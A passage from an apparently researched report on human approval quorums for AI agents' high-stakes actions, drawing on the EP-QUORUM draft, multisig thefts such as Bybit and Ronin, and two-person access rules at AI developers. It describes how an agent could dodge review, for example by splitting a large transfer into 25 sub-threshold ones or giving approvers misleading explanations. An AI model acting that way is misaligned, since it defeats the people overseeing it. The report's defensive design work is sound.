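Until September, EP-QUORUM had a weakness in its optional check for proving the order of approvals. Schrock's previous revision, dated 19 July 2026, still contained it. Each approver's form included a hash of the previous approver's form, but the hash did not cover the previous approver's signature. Someone could therefore prepare all the forms in advance and have people sign them in a different order, and the record would still appear to show the correct order.

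In revision 04, the hash also covers the previous signature, so Chen's form cannot be completed until Rivera has signed. Organisations cannot convert old records to the new format and have to collect new signatures if they want this proof of the signing order.

The corrected check is off by default, and the policy for the three officials does not switch it on. The order of their signatures therefore depends on the times the approval service writes on the forms. Even when the check is on, it shows only that Chen's signature depended on Rivera's, not when Chen signed or whether Chen looked at what Rivera had approved.

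Ordered approval also makes independent checking harder. If Okafor's turn comes only after the other two have approved, Okafor can infer their decisions from receiving the request. Schrock recommends showing later approvers the earlier decisions when the stakes are high, because a dishonest approval service could otherwise tell each person something different and every signature would still be valid.

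Software can catch some of this by comparing what each approver received, without revealing anyone's decision. For requests from an AI agent, threshold mode with that comparison seems safer than a fixed order, because each person can decide without knowing whether colleagues have already agreed.

### What remains unproven

Schrock lists 11 main test cases. Two are valid quorums that a program should accept, and the other nine each contain a fault, such as a duplicate key or an expired window. Programs in three languages have to give the same answers. Schrock calls this a consistency check, because all three programs come from the same team and are in one repository. If the team misunderstood something, all three could contain the same mistake.

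Some outside evidence supports the companion draft. Schrock reports that a program by a separate author passed 164 tests on 11 July 2026. The test set has since grown, and the result came almost two months before the correction to the ordered approvals.

Formal models, which let a computer check every case in a simplified version of a system, cover parts of the design. One model covers a quorum of two people out of two, and Schrock warns that the result does not extend to other values of k and n. The corrected ordering has no formal proof. Neither draft reports a trial with real approvers, so EP-QUORUM remains untested against an agent that misleads the people reviewing its requests, which is the most important problem here.

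### What valid signatures cannot show

A quorum makes it harder for one dishonest or coerced person to cause harm, but it does not help if enough approvers to meet the quorum collude or act under threat. It also fails if one person controls several registered identities. Schrock forbids products from claiming that a quorum is collusion-proof, and notes that the signatures at least record who took part.

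That record can deter people who know they are doing something wrong. It will do little to deter approvers who believe an agent's false explanation, because they think they are making the right decision and have no reason to fear being named.

Nor can a signature prove that someone understood the request. Schrock calls it the "gravest risk in this protocol" that an approver signs one action while believing it is another, as Bybit's signers did when their screens showed a false transfer. The companion draft deals with this in three ways:

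- The approver's software must build its display from the exact record that the hash covers. It may not use a separate description.
- For high-value actions, the policy must also fix the wording and layout, so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
- Above a limit set by the organisation, a second screen must show the most important details, such as the amount and the recipient. The operator of the approval service must not control that screen.

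An organisation can also require signed evidence of what the software was supposed to display. This can reveal a mismatch between the intended display and the action, but a compromised device could still show something else, and the approver could misread the display.

The agent may give a reason for requesting approval. It chooses one of six categories, such as "irreversibility" or "uncertainty", and can add up to 280 characters of explanation. Every approver must receive the same text, in a plain format that labels it as the agent's unverified claim. Even a good reason must not reduce the number of approvals required.

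These limits are sensible because much of AI models' persuasive advantage comes from long, fast messages. But a claim such as "The data has moved and I tested the backup this morning" fits within 280 characters, and none of the checks verifies it, so the organisation still has to provide independent evidence.

Schrock also warns against treating a threshold signature as a human quorum. Such a signature does not show that the holders of the key's shares reviewed anything, as the theft at Chainflip made clear. A request would count as approved by several people only if each holder reviewed and signed it separately.

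### Review times and refusal rates

EP-QUORUM cannot force people to read the requests they approve. Schrock acknowledges that extra approvers can make matters worse if nobody feels responsible, and the experiments on shared checking support this concern. The main remedy is to keep quorums for rare actions with serious consequences. Organisations should handle the rest with automatic limits, such as lists of permitted recipients and caps on how much an agent can do in a given period.

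Another remedy is to record when each approver received a request, first opened it and approved it. If someone approves a complicated deletion four seconds after opening it, the executing system can discount that approval, and the organisation can ask the person to explain. The approval service supplies these times, so it could falsify them. Schrock suggests having the operator sign the records, which would reveal later changes but not an entry that was false from the start.

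A very short review time is stronger evidence of a careless approval than a long one is of a careful approval. An approver can open the request, do something else and approve it ten minutes later, or look for long enough and still miss the problem, as may have happened in the Berlin circuit-board experiment. A minimum review time would still be useful for preventing instant approvals, as long as nobody treated a longer time as proof of attention.

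Organisations should also track how often people refuse. If nobody ever does, Schrock notes, either something is filtering out every bad request beforehand or the approval is a formality. But this measure works poorly for the rare actions that quorums suit best. If an approver sees 20 requests a year and each has a 5% chance of being one they should refuse, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them is bad, so even a perfect approver would often go a year without refusing anything.

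Drills can supply the missing evidence. Schrock suggests testing approvers, with their consent, by showing them a display that does not match the action they are signing. A company could run one of these drills every month and learn much more than it would from a few real requests.

### Long runs of small actions

The strongest practical objection to approval quorums is that people cannot approve every step of a long agent run. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions overnight and three people must approve each one. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the ledger in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the three would spend a combined 5.5 hours reading, not counting the time to wake them up or check any claims. Approvers would soon stop paying attention, and the agent would spend most of the night waiting.

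EP-QUORUM avoids this by covering only a few actions, so someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent can then do serious harm through steps that each look minor. The companion draft uses the example of a $2.4 million bank transfer under a policy for transfers above $100,000. An agent could move the same amount in 25 transfers of $96,000 without triggering the policy. It might do this to avoid review, or because smaller transfers went through faster.

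A daily cap on the total amount transferred would catch the 25 transfers. Other kinds of harm are harder to cap, such as an agent gradually copying private information into files it is allowed to share. The software would need to track where the information came from, as the ledger's recorder does, and require a quorum when the combined effect becomes serious.

People could also approve a whole plan, which would give them fewer and more meaningful decisions. But an agent often changes its plan when it learns something new, and Schrock requires a fresh approval if the agent expands the plan beyond what people agreed to. A useful plan would therefore need limits that still hold when the details change. For example, it could let the agent edit files in one folder overnight but exclude deletions, payments and changes to anyone's permissions.

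Another option is to require fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. After Drift, that looks reasonable only for actions that people can undo.

### Two-person rules at AI developers

AI developers already require a second person's approval for some sensitive work. The clearest published example is access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

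Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company's employees get access to model weights. They must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

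The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that nobody should have permanent access to the most important systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logs among its protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also requires several approvals for infrastructure changes, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

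These rules suit the task because requests for access are much rarer than an agent's routine commands, and a theft could not be reversed. But they are looser than EP-QUORUM in two ways. Anthropic counts the person requesting access as one of the two people, so only one other person has to agree, whereas EP-QUORUM never counts the requester. Anthropic's approval also covers a period of access, during which the employee may do many different things, while EP-QUORUM would require approval for each exact action.

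Anthropic's 2025 standard was not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", who included anyone able to request temporary access to systems that process the weights. The second person might still have stopped one of them, but the company did not promise that. Version 3 of its scaling policy does require protection against insiders, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

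Neither company's document gives figures on how often the second person refuses or how long they take to decide. Such figures would be useful to others because the companies' employees handle real, high-stakes requests, unlike volunteers in an experiment. The companies could publish the figures without revealing who the approvers are.

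## What the cases share and how a quorum could be built

In most of the thefts, a single event satisfied the whole approval rule, however many signatures the rule required:

| Case | Nominal rule | What was enough | Common cause | Measure that addresses it | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | One break-in at Sky Mavis | One company could produce five signatures | Count controllers instead of keys | A flaw that separate controllers share |
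| Ronin, 2024 | 70% of voting weight | Any signature | A faulty upgrade set the requirement to zero | A fixed minimum, tested after each upgrade | Errors in the code that enforces the minimum |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 signatures | One altered web page | All signers relied on the same page | A readable display from a separate source | A harmful request, accurately displayed |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 members | Two deceived members | Possibly one group's deception | Expiry, a delay and a higher threshold | A pending change that nobody examines |
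| KelpDAO, 2026 | 1 verifier, with several signing servers | False records from two company servers | All the signing servers used the same records | A fixed number of independent sources | Sources that one login can alter |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 validators | One software flaw | A shared networking library | Different software for different approvers | Other components they still share |

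Drift is the partial exception, because its attackers needed mistakes from two people. BlockSec concluded from that theft that protecting keys and setting a threshold are not enough. A multisig also depends on who writes the request, how the screen presents it and what the signers think it means.

The table includes only failures. A quorum that rejects a bad request rarely makes the news, so the thefts show how quorums fail but not how often they do.

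### Where approving an agent differs from signing for a wallet

Money normally leaves a multisig wallet only through the program that counts the signatures, but data in a company's database can be destroyed in several ways. An agent that cannot run the delete command may still be able to empty the tables or overwrite the records with blanks. The company has to remove those permissions from the agent's login first, or the agent could cause the same loss without the quorum's approval.

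Outsiders also watch public blockchains. Check Point's monitoring system flagged the Bybit theft as it happened, though it had no connection to the exchange's approval process. Nobody outside a company can see that its agent has a deletion pending, so a delay helps only if the company assigns someone to check pending actions.

The company's one large advantage is that it can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. For example, it can disconnect a database for a month before deleting it.

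*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can sort requests so that few of them reach people. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then lets low-risk actions run, and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone could undo them and how much damage they could do. Broad categories lead the software to block safe actions, while very narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain.

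The forbidden actions have to come first because people will approve some of them if asked, as Yan found.

### What more approvers add

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives individual approval rates for the short description and the ledger. If approvers decide independently at these rates, the same sum used for Ronin's keys gives the share of requests that each rule passes:

| Rule | Unsafe, short description | Harmless, short description | Unsafe, ledger | Harmless, ledger |
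|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 55% | 92% | 24% | 86% |
| 2-of-3 | 57% | 98% | 15% | 95% |
| 3-of-3 | 17% | 77% | 1.4% | 63% |
| 3-of-5 | 59% | 99% | 10% | 98% |
| 4-of-5 | 26% | 94% | 1.4% | 85% |

With the short description, a 2-of-3 quorum is slightly worse than one person at stopping unsafe requests, and 3-of-5 is worse still. A majority vote makes the more common choice even more likely, and most people approved the unsafe requests. A company should therefore improve what approvers see before it adds more approvers.

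With the ledger, every quorum in the table is safer than one person. Requiring all three approvals lowers the share of unsafe requests approved to 1.4%, but it blocks 37% of harmless requests, because one mistaken refusal is enough to reject a request. A 4-of-5 rule approves the same share of unsafe requests and far more harmless ones, because it tolerates one mistaken refusal.

Requiring four of five approvals can also be quicker than requiring three of three. If each approver has a 70% chance of answering within an hour, there is a 53% chance that at least four of five will answer in that time, compared with a 34% chance that all three will. But the company then needs five people who are separately controlled and stay attentive, which a small company may not have.

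At the 86% approval rate of Anthropic's testers, a 2-of-3 quorum would pass 95% of dangerous commands and a 3-of-3 quorum 64%.

### One mistake that everyone shares

These estimates fail if something misleads all the approvers at once. Rausand's risk assessment teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures*, list several models that engineers use for such shared failures.

Suppose a harmful request has a probability c of coming with something that makes every approver say yes, such as a false screen. Otherwise, the quorum passes it with probability q. The total risk is

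c + (1 − c)q

and no number of approvers can bring it below c.

The volunteers saw accurate information, so their error rates do not include mistakes caused by false screens. If c, the chance that false screens lead every approver to approve an unsafe request, is 0.05, a 3-of-3 quorum using the ledger passes 6.3% of unsafe requests instead of 1.4%. Requiring five approvals out of five lowers this only to 5.1% and blocks more than half of the harmless requests. Keeping three approvers and reducing c to 0.01 lowers it to 2.4% without blocking any more harmless requests.

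Engineers often estimate shared failures with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts at once. Punnekkat calls it the de facto model because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives the example of two computer disks that hold the same data. Each disk fails at a rate of 0.017 per year, and 8% of the failures come from overheating that destroys both. If we treat the rate as a yearly probability and assume nobody replaces a failed disk during the year, the chance of losing both disks is about 0.08 × 0.017 + (0.92 × 0.017)², or 0.0016. If the disks failed independently, it would be 0.017², or 0.0003. Overheating makes losing both disks more than five times as likely, although it causes few of the individual failures.

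Approvers can share mistakes even when every screen is accurate, because some requests are hard for anyone to judge. If a fifth of each person's mistakes with the ledger were shared, a 3-of-3 quorum would pass 5.6% of unsafe requests. If all of them were shared, it would pass 24.2%, the same as one person. The experiment tested people separately, so it does not show where a real quorum would fall in this range. A company could use planted requests to find out for its own approvers.

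The model's main simplification, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states, is that the common cause disables every component. That fits a false display that deceives every approver, but a persuasive message may convince only two of three. That is enough under a 2-of-3 rule but not under a 3-of-3 rule, so a higher threshold gives some protection against persuasion but none against a display that deceives everyone.

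### The parts of a stronger quorum

Six design choices follow from the cases, with different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Design choice | Case behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separately controlled approvers | Ronin, 2022 | Inferred from thefts |
| Independent evidence | Bybit and KelpDAO | Fuller prompts tested on individuals; the rest inferred from thefts |
| Exact and expiring approvals | Drift | Checks tested in software; benefit inferred from the theft |
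| A delay with an easy veto | Drift | Inferred from thefts |
| Limits on the agent's contact with approvers | Drift | Tested on opinions, but not on approvals |
| A stricter rule for changing the rule | KelpDAO and Ronin, 2024 | Inferred from thefts |
| All six together | None | Untried |

**Separately controlled approvers.** A company cannot give every approver a separate login server, approval app and administrator. It should first remove from the approval process anything the agent can reach, because the approvers are supposed to check the agent's request.

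**Independent evidence.** Approvers should see the executing system's description of an action next to the rule the action might break. When Hossain and colleagues tested their detection software without the user's restriction, it found only 37.5% of the cumulative violations, down from 86.2%, and its false alarms rose from 4.2% to 12.5%. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own words.

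A separate program can also check requests before they run. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service comparing transactions with fixed policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. The service would also have needed to check the signatures, because the transfer details on Safe's servers apparently looked normal.

**Exact and expiring approvals.** Each approval should cover one action under one version of the policy, and lapse if either changes. Approvals should also expire, but the time limit has to allow for any required delay. If approvals last 24 hours and the action has to wait 48, it can never run. The company can instead allow 24 hours for collecting approvals, wait another 48, and let the action run only during the following hour. The oldest approval would then be up to 73 hours old, not far short of the five-day limit on the age of Drift's stolen signatures. Unlike in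 Drift's case, everyone could see the pending action for the last two days and cancel it.

**A delay with an easy veto.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends "clearance periods", during which people can intervene before a transaction between organisations' agents becomes final. A company also has to decide what effect one objection has. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule for authorising changes by AI systems, under which a request fails if anyone with a veto rejects it or if rejections reach a set number. Otherwise, it passes if it has enough approvals and goes to further review if it doesn't.

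The further review makes an easy veto more practical because a mistaken objection does not end a request permanently. It only means that someone has to supply the missing evidence and a person has to reopen the request. Approvers can therefore act on a doubt they cannot yet prove, whereas they would hesitate to object if an objection were final.

The agent should give approvers one short reason for its request and should not be able to chat with them. It should not know who they are, and a refusal should close the request. These limits are easy enough to adopt without waiting for a test on approvers.

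**Stricter approval for rule changes.** When its bridge reopened after the 2022 theft, Ronin gave a group called governors the power to add or remove validators, upgrade the programs and change the thresholds, while the validators continued to sign withdrawals. The governors could hold only one vote at a time, so nobody could hide a harmful change among several others. Separating these powers is sensible, but it did not prevent an upgrade two years later that reduced the threshold to zero. Voters can approve an upgrade without noticing a mistake in it, so someone also has to test the new version.

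Permissions need the same protection as thresholds. LayerZero Labs now requires several people to review any change that would give a login wider access to its systems. It also plans to raise its default to three verifiers out of three, which protects customers who never look at the setting. The equivalent default for an agent would require the full quorum for any new type of destructive action until someone deliberately relaxes the rule.

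### Where these choices conflict

**Independent judgement and shared information.** Approvers who see their colleagues' decisions may defer to them, but hiding the decisions can also hide a useful warning. At the ledger's rates, one person has refused nine out of ten of the harmful requests that pass a 2-of-3 quorum, and telling the other two about that refusal could save the database.

The refusal alone is weak evidence, though. Of the harmless requests, 31% would get exactly one refusal from the three people, compared with 13% of the harmful requests, because most harmful requests would get at least two. The colleagues need the person's reason for refusing, preferably a fact they can check.

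Schrock prefers to show earlier decisions when the stakes are high. A compromise is to have everyone privately record a decision and a reason, then reveal them all before the delay begins, along with what each person's screen showed. Approvers could then withdraw an approval but not a refusal, because otherwise two people who had approved could pressure the one who had refused. Nobody has tested this arrangement on agents' requests. EP-QUORUM's checks do not cover withdrawn approvals, so the company would have to build the withdrawal into the delay.

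**Safety and speed.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that human review makes a system slower and harder to scale. Ronin reduced this burden by requiring more approval only for larger withdrawals. Withdrawals below $1 million needed 70% of validator signatures, and larger ones needed 90%. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also needed human review and were subject to a seven-day process. Both 2022 withdrawals would have been in this top group.

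Tiers like these encourage an attacker to split a large action into small ones. Ronin therefore limited total withdrawals to $50 million a day, not counting those in the largest tier. An attacker with 70% of the signatures could still take nearly that much each day in amounts just below $1 million. An administrator could also reset the limit if withdrawals reached it early in the day, so it would not stop anyone who controlled that administrator's account. For an agent, any increase in such a limit should fall under the stricter rule.

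Refusing whenever information is missing also prevents some harmless work from finishing. When Hossain and colleagues gave their software incomplete records and had it block anything it could not classify, 76.7% of harmless runs finished, compared with 83.3% for the same agent with complete records. Better record-keeping would recover some of that work without making the rule less strict.

**More approvers and fatigue.** In one of Cymek's experiments, sharing responsibility caused each person to find 25% fewer failures. If a quorum had the same effect on people using the ledger, each would refuse 57% of unsafe requests instead of 76%. A 2-of-3 quorum would then pass 40% of unsafe requests, which is worse than the 24% for one person who feels fully responsible. A 3-of-3 quorum would pass 8%, almost six times the earlier estimate.

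Individual feedback seemed to prevent this loss in Cymek's experiments, so a company should provide it before adding another approver. The company should also keep the number of real requests low enough for people to check each one properly. Two requests a week take six hours of staff time if three people spend an hour on each.

### The database request again

The company from the opening example requires two of its three approvers to agree before its agent can delete the old customer database.

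For this kind of deletion, the company could require all three approvals. At the ledger's rates, that would block an additional 13% of harmful requests and an additional 31% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the change is worthwhile when losing the database would cost at least 2,350 times as much as a mistaken refusal. If a mistaken refusal costs $100 in storage and staff time, the break-even loss is about $235,000, and losing the only copy of the customers' records could easily cost more.

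The company picks an engineer who works with the agent, an engineer from another team and the head of customer support, each with a named substitute. None of them can reset another's login. The agent's login cannot delete, empty or overwrite the database or its backups, and the agent does not maintain the approval software.

The company also splits the job into two steps. The agent first asks to disconnect the old copy, which one approver can allow because anyone on call can reconnect it within minutes. The copy then stays disconnected for 35 days, long enough for monthly jobs, such as billing, to run at least once. If the agent has confused the two databases, customers will notice almost immediately, and the company will have a short outage instead of a permanent loss. If a forgotten program still needs the old copy, its failure will alert the company.

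After 35 days, the agent asks for the deletion and gives one short reason. The database server records the exact request and writes the description the approvers see. The approval screen leaves out the agent's explanation but lists the two facts the request depends on: a working backup exists, and the newer system has all the data.

Each approver checks something different. The engineer who works with the agent restores part of the backup on a machine that the agent can't reach. The other engineer reads the network's own log for programs that tried to connect during the 35 days. The head of support compares customers' records in the two systems.

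Dividing the work this way gives the company three sources of evidence, but it is safe only because all three must approve. Under the old 2-of-3 rule, two people who had not looked for a problem could outvote the only person who had found it.

Looking up a few customers would be a weak check. If the newer system lacked 1% of the records, a random sample of 20 customers would include a missing one only 18% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 300. The head of support should instead run a program that compares every record, and someone other than the agent should write it.

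The three have 24 hours to decide without seeing one another's answers. If any of them refuses, the request closes until a person reopens it. If all three approve, the server reveals their decisions and reasons, notifies the staff on call and waits 48 hours. Any approver or anyone on call can cancel the request during that time.

Just before deleting anything, the server checks that the request and the policy have not changed, that nobody has cancelled and that the backup still works. If the backup failed the night before, the approvals lapse and the old copy stays.

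An attacker who controls the database server could still falsify its description or ignore the missing approvals. The company can limit the damage by keeping the backup with a different provider, under a login that neither the server nor the agent holds.
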